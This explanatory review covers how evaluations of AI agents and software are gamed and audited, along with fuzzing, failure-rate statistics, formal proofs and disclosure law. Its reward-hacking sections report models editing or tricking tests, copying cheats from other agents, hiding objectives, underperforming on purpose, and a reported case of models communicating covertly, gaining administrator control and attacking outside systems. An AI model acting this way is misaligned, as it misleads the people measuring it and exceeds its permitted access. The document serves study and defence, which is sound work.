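Modern language models have much more information about what people want, but they still exploit flaws in their tests. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, describes its tests of OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Instead, its program found the correct answer inside the running scoring program and returned it. It also disabled part of the timing, so it seemed to run almost infinitely fast.

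METR found that o3 exploited flaws in its tests in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. The behaviour was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, occurring in roughly 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did it every time. o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which made it easier to exploit, but those tasks may also have been harder, and METR couldn't separate these two explanations for the higher rate.

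These figures are probably too low. For RE-Bench, METR's staff investigated suspiciously high scores, and for HCAST they had another model flag suspicious runs for them to read. When they tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, each missed cases the other found.

METR also added instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times, counting how often o3's first response contained a plan to game the test. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

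| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to game the test |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the result will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

With 20 runs each, the gap between 80% and 70% is only two runs, so none of the instructions clearly helped. People attempting METR's tasks could earn more by scoring higher, but METR knows of only one who gamed a task the way the models did.

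When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics task fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions did fit. o3 gave the "no" answers after writing the plan, so they show that it can recognise the problem, but not that this recognition influenced the plan. Even so, a lack of information about what the designers wanted can't explain the graphics case, though it does explain Sims's creatures.

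### Tests that no honest answer can pass

METR's staff had to read each suspicious run and decide whether it was a clever solution or a trick. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, found a way to avoid most of this work. On an ordinary benchmark,

pass rate = share solved properly + share passed by a shortcut,

and the score alone doesn't separate the two. Zhong and colleagues made the first share zero by changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. If a task asks for a function that adds two numbers, for instance, the altered test might require 2 + 2 to equal 5. They told the agents to follow the instructions, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

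ImpossibleBench altered 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, and 103 self-contained programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Each task had one version with a single wrong expected value and another with two tests that contradicted each other. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a wrong value and 54% of those with a contradiction. It passed three of the 103 LiveCodeBench problems with a wrong value (2.9%).

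Claude models mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. OpenAI's models used more varied methods. Some of their programs checked for the test's input and returned the expected answer, and others redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

A pass is strong but not conclusive evidence of a shortcut. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate fell almost to zero. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from programs written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests. The pass rate also doesn't count agents that tried a shortcut and failed.

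Instructions mattered much more here than in METR's experiment, at least on the simpler problems. On the LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. The 92% is hard to interpret, because the loosest instructions told the agent both to follow the description and to pass every test, which was impossible. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent hand a faulty task back to a person worked better. It reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

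Stronger models generally gamed these tests more often, although newer Claude models did so less than an older one. Rogero finds that later studies have conflicting results on this trend. On one benchmark of long programming tasks, more capable models gamed the tests less. But in June 2026 METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had gamed METR's software tasks more often than any other public model tested with the same setup. METR therefore didn't consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities.

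### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's code, so one agent can learn a shortcut from another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. The experiments used tasks from ImpossibleBench and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Every agent had instructions not to bypass the tests, and to report the problem if it couldn't complete the task as described.

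Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier submissions, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When given that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents given an empty record without the sentence.

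Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This gap may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat, because a problem that is easy to cheat on will produce more cheats both in the record and afterwards. Vaid therefore also planted cheats, and found that one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 of its runs.

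Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take the acceptance as permission, or because the cheat shows them a method that passes. The evidence supports both explanations. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The code was the same, so the label mattered, but 68% is still high. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

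Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. In a separate experiment with teams of 256 and no cheat to copy, 2 of 159 agents cheated, so group size wasn't the cause.

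Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was already marked as accepted in the record. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, which would prevent the system from endorsing many of these shortcuts.

### Auditing the tests first

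Researchers can also look for the loopholes before any agent takes the test. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, checked ten popular benchmarks with two main questions. Does completing the task require the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure? And does a passing grade mean that the agent completed the task? Seven benchmarks failed on the first question, and seven failed on the second. Some of the flaws had large effects:

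| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | An empty reply passes whenever the agent should refuse a request | 38% for doing nothing |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | The agent can overwrite the test files | 100% possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench, programs for graphics processors | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape of the data | Correctness overstated by about 31 percentage points |
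| OSWorld, tasks in a web browser | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score understated by 28 points |

On the airline tasks, an agent that did nothing outperformed one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 35%. The OSWorld flaw lowered scores, so auditors who look only for ways to cheat would miss it.

Automated audits have since found more of these flaws. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent that scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks without solving any tasks. It scored about 98% on the seventh and 73% on OSWorld. The following month, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) described BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to study a benchmark, list its flaws and build a working exploit. The exploit may use only information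 and actions available to a model taking the test.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, including OSWorld, and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. The worst flaws usually involved a grader that shared the agent's working environment or relied on results the agent could alter. SWE-bench Verified, for example, ran its tests where the agent's files could change the reported results, so a nine-line file could make failed tests count as passes.

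Repairing the flaws often didn't help for long. A second coding agent patched each benchmark, which blocked nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack then found new ones. Only four of the patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Wang and colleagues then repeated the cycle on four better-designed benchmarks. After three rounds, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks on each, and none on OSWorld or WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. Unlike KataGo's defenders, who could only train against each new attack, a benchmark's designers can move the grader out of the agent's reach. The benchmarks that resisted repair need to be redesigned in this way.

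BenchJack was instructed to look for exploits, so its results don't show how often agents exploit tests unprompted, but there is separate evidence that they do. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post on a NIST research blog, report that models solved some hacking exercises by finding the answers online. GPT-5 did so three times and o3 once, across 40 exercises. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it examined tried to get around the rules of its hacking tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

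### Tests that reject correct answers

Tests can also reject correct solutions. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had asked for.

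The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its model found difficult. If the other 362 problems are sound, the share for the whole benchmark is 82 in 500, or 16.4%. An honest solver that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so high scores were becoming hard to interpret.

These faulty problems accidentally resemble those in ImpossibleBench, since passing one suggests that the model had information it shouldn't have had. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it correctly recalled that a later version of the software had introduced an option that the tests required but the description didn't. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. Recalling an answer inflates a score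 as exploiting a loophole does, although the agent hasn't tampered with anything.

OpenAI's audit found that correct solutions can fail, although Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that incorrect solutions can pass. Incorrect solutions can also pass SWE-bench Verified. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of its tasks without a correct repair, enough to make 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

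OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which seemed less affected by leaked answers. Three months later, BenchJack got a near-perfect score on SWE-bench Pro without solving any tasks. In June 2026 the coding company Cursor had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark. According to Rogero, the reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

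### Whether gaming a test predicts behaviour elsewhere

Researchers can learn only about the test from the existence of a loophole. They can also learn something about an agent that uses the loophole against instructions, but they disagree about how much.

One view is that agents that exploit their tests are just optimising a bad measure. METR calls the behaviour unsurprising in one sense, because reinforcement learning strengthens strategies that earn high rewards, and gaming a test is an effective way to earn them. Similar behaviour can arise without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites image classifiers that learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital had taken the scan, because some hospitals had more cases. They did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. Nobody would call these classifiers dishonest, and the obvious remedy is better data. Cheating rates also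 differ widely between settings, which makes it harder to infer a general tendency to cheat from a single test. GPT-5, for example, cheated on 76% of one set of impossible tasks and 2.9% of another.

The best evidence for wider effects comes from a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. As Rogero summarises it, models that learned to game their training tasks became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research, though nobody had trained them to do either. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

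Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that gaming the task is acceptable. The model can then learn the trick without learning to break a rule. If this reduces the other misbehaviour, that misbehaviour must depend partly on whether training presented the trick as acceptable. Researchers don't fully understand why the method works, and later work has found gaps in it.

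The two views are compatible, because a bad measure can explain how a model learns to cheat without explaining what else the model learns from being rewarded for it. Vaid's results concern a different kind of carry-over, since seeing a cheat doesn't change a model's weights. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had first seen an empty record. Most of this effect seems to have disappeared when the conversation ended. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, and in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

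An agent can also cause harm outside a test by trying to pass it. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. Rogero reports that for more than two months before the attack, the models had been exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed, then revoked the models' access, repaired the flaws they had used and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they reached the internet.

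## Judging a search: planted flaws and searches that find nothing

OpenAI found out what its models were doing only when one of its systems crashed. If nobody has reported a problem, the system may be safe, or nobody may have looked hard enough. To tell which, researchers need to know how good their searches are. One way to measure this is to plant flaws and count how many a search finds. If a search finds nothing, researchers can use statistics to put an upper bound on how common failures are, but only under assumptions that an attacker can break.

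### Planted flaws in software

The number of flaws a tool finds doesn't show how many it missed. As NYU Tandon's *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder* points out, this is true whether the tool finds 10 bugs or 100. Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues (2016), in *LAVA*, dealt with this by automatically adding bugs to existing programs. Their system runs a program, tracks where each part of the input goes, and edits the source code so that a rare value in the input causes a memory error. If the value were common, ordinary use would expose the bug. The researchers know where every planted bug is, so they can calculate

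detection rate = planted flaws found / flaws planted.

The rate at which a search finds planted flaws also gives a rough estimate of how many natural flaws it missed. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the systems found 77% of the planted flaws and 18 flaws that nobody had planted. If the natural flaws were as easy to find as the planted ones, the code would have contained about 18 / 0.77 ≈ 23 of them, and the systems would have missed only about five. That seems too few for 54 million lines of code, so the natural flaws were probably harder to find.

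Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, doubted that LAVA's bugs were realistic enough. Many researchers tested their fuzzers on LAVA-M, four standard utilities with LAVA bugs added, but the bugs followed a simple pattern, so fairly simple techniques could find all of them. A fuzzer built to recognise the pattern would score well without being any better at finding real bugs. Klees and colleagues had a similar worry about the programs from an earlier DARPA contest, which averaged only 1,774 lines of code.

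*Magma* (2020) uses real bugs instead. It puts 118 bugs that developers had already fixed back into newer versions of seven widely used programs and libraries. Hazimeh and Herrera (2026) explain in *The Impact of Magma* that the benchmark distinguishes between reaching a bug, triggering it and detecting it. This helps to diagnose a weak fuzzer. A fuzzer that reaches the faulty code but never triggers the bug needs better inputs, and one that triggers the bug without detecting it needs a better way to detect errors. But people had already found all 118 bugs, so a good score on Magma may be weak evidence that a fuzzer can find bugs that everyone has missed.

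### Counting crashes instead of flaws

Researchers who don't know which bugs a program contains often count crashes. Klees and colleagues examined 32 papers on new fuzzing methods and found problems with the experiments in all of them. Most of the papers counted crashing inputs and used a rule of thumb to remove duplicates. One common rule counts two crashing inputs separately if they made the program run different parts of its code.

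Klees and colleagues tested this rule on cxxfilt, a small programming tool. Two fuzzers, AFL and its successor AFLFast, produced 57,142 crashes that the rule counted as different. The researchers ran every crashing input on 812 versions of the program to see which repair stopped each crash, and nine repairs accounted for nearly all of them. Another rule, which groups crashes by the functions that were running at the time, did better but still counted the nine bugs as 595. It also put some different bugs in the same group, so a researcher who kept one crash from each group could have discarded the only evidence of a bug.

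Chance can also make the worse fuzzer look better. On another program, one run of AFL found about 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast found about 800. Over 30 runs, the median was about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. The starting input mattered too. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashes on that program when it started from an empty file, but only 24 when it started from a small non-empty one, about as many as AFL.

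Every run on cxxfilt found the same three bugs, but none found all nine. Klees and colleagues suggest that a fuzzer might do better if it occasionally discarded its progress and restarted. They recommend that researchers test a fuzzer on known bugs, run it many times for at least 24 hours each, and try several starting inputs. Six years later, *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* reviewed 150 more papers and tried to reproduce the claims of eight, but couldn't fully reproduce them.

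### Planted behaviours in language models

AI researchers use planted flaws in auditing games, in which teams investigate a model without knowing what is wrong with it. In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues gave a model a reward-hacking objective and trained it to conceal that objective. Three of four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 game, auditors who could only prompt the models and read their replies couldn't identify the ones that were deliberately doing badly on tests.

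People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore gave the auditor's job to an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it, an idea from the 2025 game. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

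The agent questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. The agent had 16 tries at each model with each set of tools:

| Tools | Share of runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and an adjustment to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, and records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
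| Chat, and many replies whose openings a helper model had written | 51.6% |
| Chat, and many samples of the model writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many samples of the model continuing plain text | 58.0% |

The last three tools worked much better when a helper model produced a varied set of prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it often ignored the tools. In two thirds of the runs where text continuation was available, the agent never used it. Other tools distracted it. When it had records of test conversations, it asked the model about a third as many questions as usual and often pursued suspicions it had picked up from the records. Results on planted flaws therefore depend on both the tool and its user, and a better agent might get more out of the same tools.

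Tools that examine a model's internal activity sometimes helped. One raised the agent's success at finding a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. But two of the prompting tools found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

### Whether planted flaws are easier to find

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models with natural flaws. They deliberately trained each behaviour into the models, and such narrow training changes a small part of a model in ways researchers can read. A flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out across the model.

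Their results give some support to this objection. Text continuation did best on the models trained on documents, with a success rate of up to 86.6%. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may write another one when asked to continue some text. In that case the tool is partly detecting how the researchers planted the behaviour, much as a fuzzer can learn LAVA's pattern. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

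But planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones, because the researchers trained these models to hide them. The models also had quirks before the experiment began. An agent that reported one of these quirks could have found a real flaw and still received no credit.

A search that misses planted flaws is clearly unreliable, but finding them is no guarantee, since it may still miss natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which kind is most like a future model with a real problem. Average success across their tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest kind of model to 22.2% on the hardest, so a benchmark with only the easiest kind would have produced more than twice the success rate of one with only the hardest.

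### A test with no failures

Suppose that testers send a chatbot 3,000 requests and none of the replies is harmful. If each request has a chance p of causing a failure, the chance of 3,000 good replies in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The largest p that would still give such a result 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which is p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%. This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. It still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the testers would need about three million requests without a failure.

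The calculation assumes that the test requests are independent, that they come from the same mix as real requests, and that the testers notice every failure. An attacker breaks the second assumption by looking for requests that fail. Suppose one request in 100,000 always gets a harmful reply. A random test of 3,000 requests would miss all of these 97% of the time, but an attacker who finds one can use it again and again.

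Even an attack that rarely works becomes dangerous if the attacker can repeat it. With a 1 in 10,000 chance per try, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 tries is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If testers tried the same attack 3,000 times, there would be a 74% chance that every attempt failed. They could easily conclude that the attack doesn't work, although a persistent attacker would probably succeed with it.

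This formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. The true figure could be lower, for instance if the company bans the attacker's account after a few hundred attempts. It could also be higher, because an adaptive attacker learns from each failure. Teams of AI agents that attacked Gemini 4 Argon may have learned in this way. They succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. If their chance of success had stayed the same, they would have succeeded in about 26 scenarios within 320 attempts, but they succeeded in 34. With only 100 scenarios, some of this difference could be luck.

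### Behaviours seen only once

A tester can learn more from an unsuccessful search by looking at what else happened during it. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate the probability of something that has never happened before. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tells how they used it while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. Barakat, in *Towards the absence of bugs*, gives the formula as

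chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N,

where N is the number of observations so far and n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. A birdwatcher who keeps seeing species for the first time will have many on the list that they have seen only once, and should expect more new ones. If they have seen every species dozens of times, a new one is unlikely.

Marcel Böhme applied this to software in *STADS* (2018), which treats a program's behaviours as species and each test input as a sighting. If a fuzzer has tried 100,000 inputs and seen 20 behaviours exactly once each, the chance that the next input shows something new is about 20 / 100,000, or 0.02%. If no input has exposed an error, this is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next one will, because an error would be a new behaviour. The limit is less reliable if the tester only records which lines of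 code have run, because an unusual value can cause an error in a line that has already run many times.

The formula assumes that each input is an independent draw from an unchanging source. A coverage-guided fuzzer violates this assumption because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. Suppose a program checks four bytes one at a time and crashes when all four are right. A fuzzer that changes one byte per mutation can't cause the crash from an input with no correct bytes. Once it has found an input with three correct bytes, each mutation of that input has a 1 in 1,024 chance of causing the crash.

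Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that estimates designed for random fuzzing greatly understate the risk that remains after coverage-guided fuzzing. An engineer who relied on those estimates might stop when the risk seemed acceptable, although reaching that level could take a campaign orders of magnitude longer. Böhme and Liyanage developed new estimates that allow for the bias. A human attacker is harder to allow for, because they might abandon one approach and invent another unlike any earlier input.

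The formula can also overstate the risk because pieces of code often run together, a problem that *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) addresses. In the example above, the 20 behaviours seen once might be 20 pieces of a single function that ran on one input. That would be only one surprise, so the chance of another would be closer to 1 in 100,000 than to 1 in 5,000. A tester who ignores this may keep fuzzing when there is little left to find.

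### Forecasting rare failures

A company might test a chatbot on a few thousand requests and then receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict failures at the larger scale from tests in which none had occurred. A language model can reply differently to the same request, so a request it nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful reply. The researchers measured this chance for each request and looked at how the highest chance grew as they added requests.

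They found that, for the riskiest requests, −log p tends to shrink by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest of 100 requests has a 10⁻⁸ chance of getting a harmful reply and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance, the exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have a 10⁻² chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 a 10⁻¹ chance. A test that sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have found nothing.

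In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to predict how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true chance 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A forecast that is too low is the more dangerous mistake because it makes a model look safer than it is.

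They also predicted the chance of getting at least one harmful reply from a large number of requests. This chance could be high even when no single request was likely to get one. With 1,000 test requests, their predictions were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

These errors are large, but a test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, not a forecast. Despite the errors, a forecast that a failure is likely can give a company reason to fix the model before release. The method requires sampling many replies to each request, which takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes the same kind of forecast with a more efficient estimate of each request's risk.

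Jones and colleagues assumed that the later requests would come from the same source as the test requests, and they didn't test attackers who adapt to the model. They also checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, but going from thousands of requests to billions requires forecasting to a million times its size. They note that searching directly for the worst request can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place.

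### Proof instead of search

Statistics can lower the upper limit on a failure rate, but not to zero. A proof can bring it to zero if someone has stated exactly what counts as a failure. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a proof assistant lets a programmer write down what a piece of code should do and then prove that it always does so, even in cases nobody thought to test. Dullien proved something similar by hand for one tiny program, the password server.

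Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. The proof for the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the work also exposed bugs that had gone undetected for years.

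The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for continuously fuzzing open-source software, and the proofs start from the same places in the code as its fuzzers do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says that the proofs cover 239 of these starting points and show that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try a noticeable fraction of them.

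The comparison with seL4 makes the progress look somewhat greater than it was. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification says, which is a stronger result than showing that a program finishes normally, since that program can still give a wrong answer. The change in scale is still enormous. Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude produced a billion lines of proof for the project. No person could read that much, but nobody needs to, because a small program checks every step. People do need to read the statement that the proof establishes, and Keles warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

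The library proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't cover larger inputs, other ways of using the libraries, or hardware that departs from the model, such as a memory chip that flips a bit. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for the much more common x86 processors that covers a whole running program. It applies to the compiled program instead of the source code, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being free of bugs.

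Flaws can also remain in software that a proof assumes is correct, and a search can test that assumption. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. According to the results quoted in jmason.ie's 2026 piece of the same title, the fuzzer found no memory errors in the library's own code in 105 million runs. It did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover, including a buffer overflow in the supporting software that every Lean program relies on.

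A proof also can't show that a program follows a rule nobody has written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with implicit rules about how software should work. These bugs rarely cause failures that automatic tools detect, so a program could pass every check in the library proofs and still contain them. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs, partly on known past bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. A proof about a chatbot's safety would need an exact test for harmful replies, which Carlini didn't know how to write.

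## Permission to search and disclosure of findings

Anyone who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell, how much to publish and when. An outsider may also need permission to search, because a system's terms of service often forbid the tests that would reveal a flaw.

### Deadlines for software flaws

In coordinated disclosure, the finder first reports the flaw to the party that can fix it and publishes later. A deadline discourages that party from ignoring the report. Google's Project Zero, the team that analysed FORCEDENTRY, gives vendors 90 days. It used to publish the details as soon as a patch came out, but The Record's *Google's Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure rules to add patch cushion* (2021) explains that the team then added 30 days for users to install the patch, which can take weeks in a complex corporate network.

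If a vendor releases a patch on day 85, Project Zero publishes the details on day 115. If there is no patch by day 90, it publishes them anyway. Attackers can then read about an unpatched flaw, but so can users, who might switch off the affected feature.

Willis (2025) describes a trial of earlier notices that the team began in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report, and the deadline. The notice doesn't reveal the flaw, but companies that build the vendor's code into their own products know to expect a patch.

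### Why AI flaws fit this badly

These rules work best when a flaw has one owner, who can write a patch that removes it. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains why machine learning often doesn't meet these conditions. A model's behaviour comes from data, so there is rarely a faulty line of code to correct. In one contest to protect image classifiers, the winning entry needed extra training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. Attacks still worked more than half the time. OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3 but decided not to retrain the model to fix it, because the estimated $4.6 million cost wasn't justified.

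A repair can also create a new weakness. For example, a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in a picture may make it easier to make a tank appear where there is none.

Lohn and Hoffman wanted disclosures to reach users as well as vendors. If a phone's maker can't fix its face recognition, the owner can still turn it off. British government policy, by contrast, treated flaws in "vulnerable-by-design" software as not worth disclosing, because the software would still be insecure after any one flaw was fixed. If officials applied that reasoning to AI, users might never learn what risks they were taking.

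Chatbots have weakened two of the brief's points. Lohn and Hoffman expected many flaws to affect only one user's customised model, but millions of people use the same chatbot model, and a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. They also thought demonstrations were fairly safe to publish because attacks on machine learning rarely worked outside the laboratory, but a jailbreak consists only of text, so anyone can copy it. Their advice to rely on mitigations more than patches is still sound. Anthropic's classifiers, for instance, are separate from the chatbot, so the company can update them without retraining it.

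It can also be unclear who is responsible for fixing a flaw. Suppose a researcher gets a shop's chatbot to reveal customers' records. The fault might lie in the model, in the shop's instructions to it, or in the software that connects it to the database, and a different company may be responsible for each. If the model's weights are public, nobody can update every copy.

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting system for such cases in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would use a standard form, so developers could reproduce and rank the flaws more easily. Developers would accept reports of many kinds of flaw, not only security holes, and promise legal protection to people who followed the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone affected. Sharing reports would help most with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. But it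 wouldn't oblige any of those companies to act, and each additional recipient would make a leak more likely.

### The legal position of outside researchers

A red team has the owner's permission, and a bounty program gives participants permission for particular tests. Other researchers usually have no permission beyond the terms of service that every customer accepts, which commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A company can end a study by closing the researcher's account.

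The main US law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits access without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people don't break this law merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. That makes it harder to treat a breach of a website's terms as a crime. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a test for biased answers may not count as security research. Companies can still sue, including for breach of contract.

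US copyright law creates another uncertainty because it prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and one already covered security research. In 2024 the Office declined to recommend another for research into bias and other harmful outputs of generative AI. It reasoned that the researchers' main obstacles, such as having their accounts closed, came from the companies' control of their platforms, not from this part of copyright law. The Office didn't declare the research illegal, but the researchers didn't get the explicit protection they had asked for. Exemptions from that round last until October 2027, so this was still the position in 2026.

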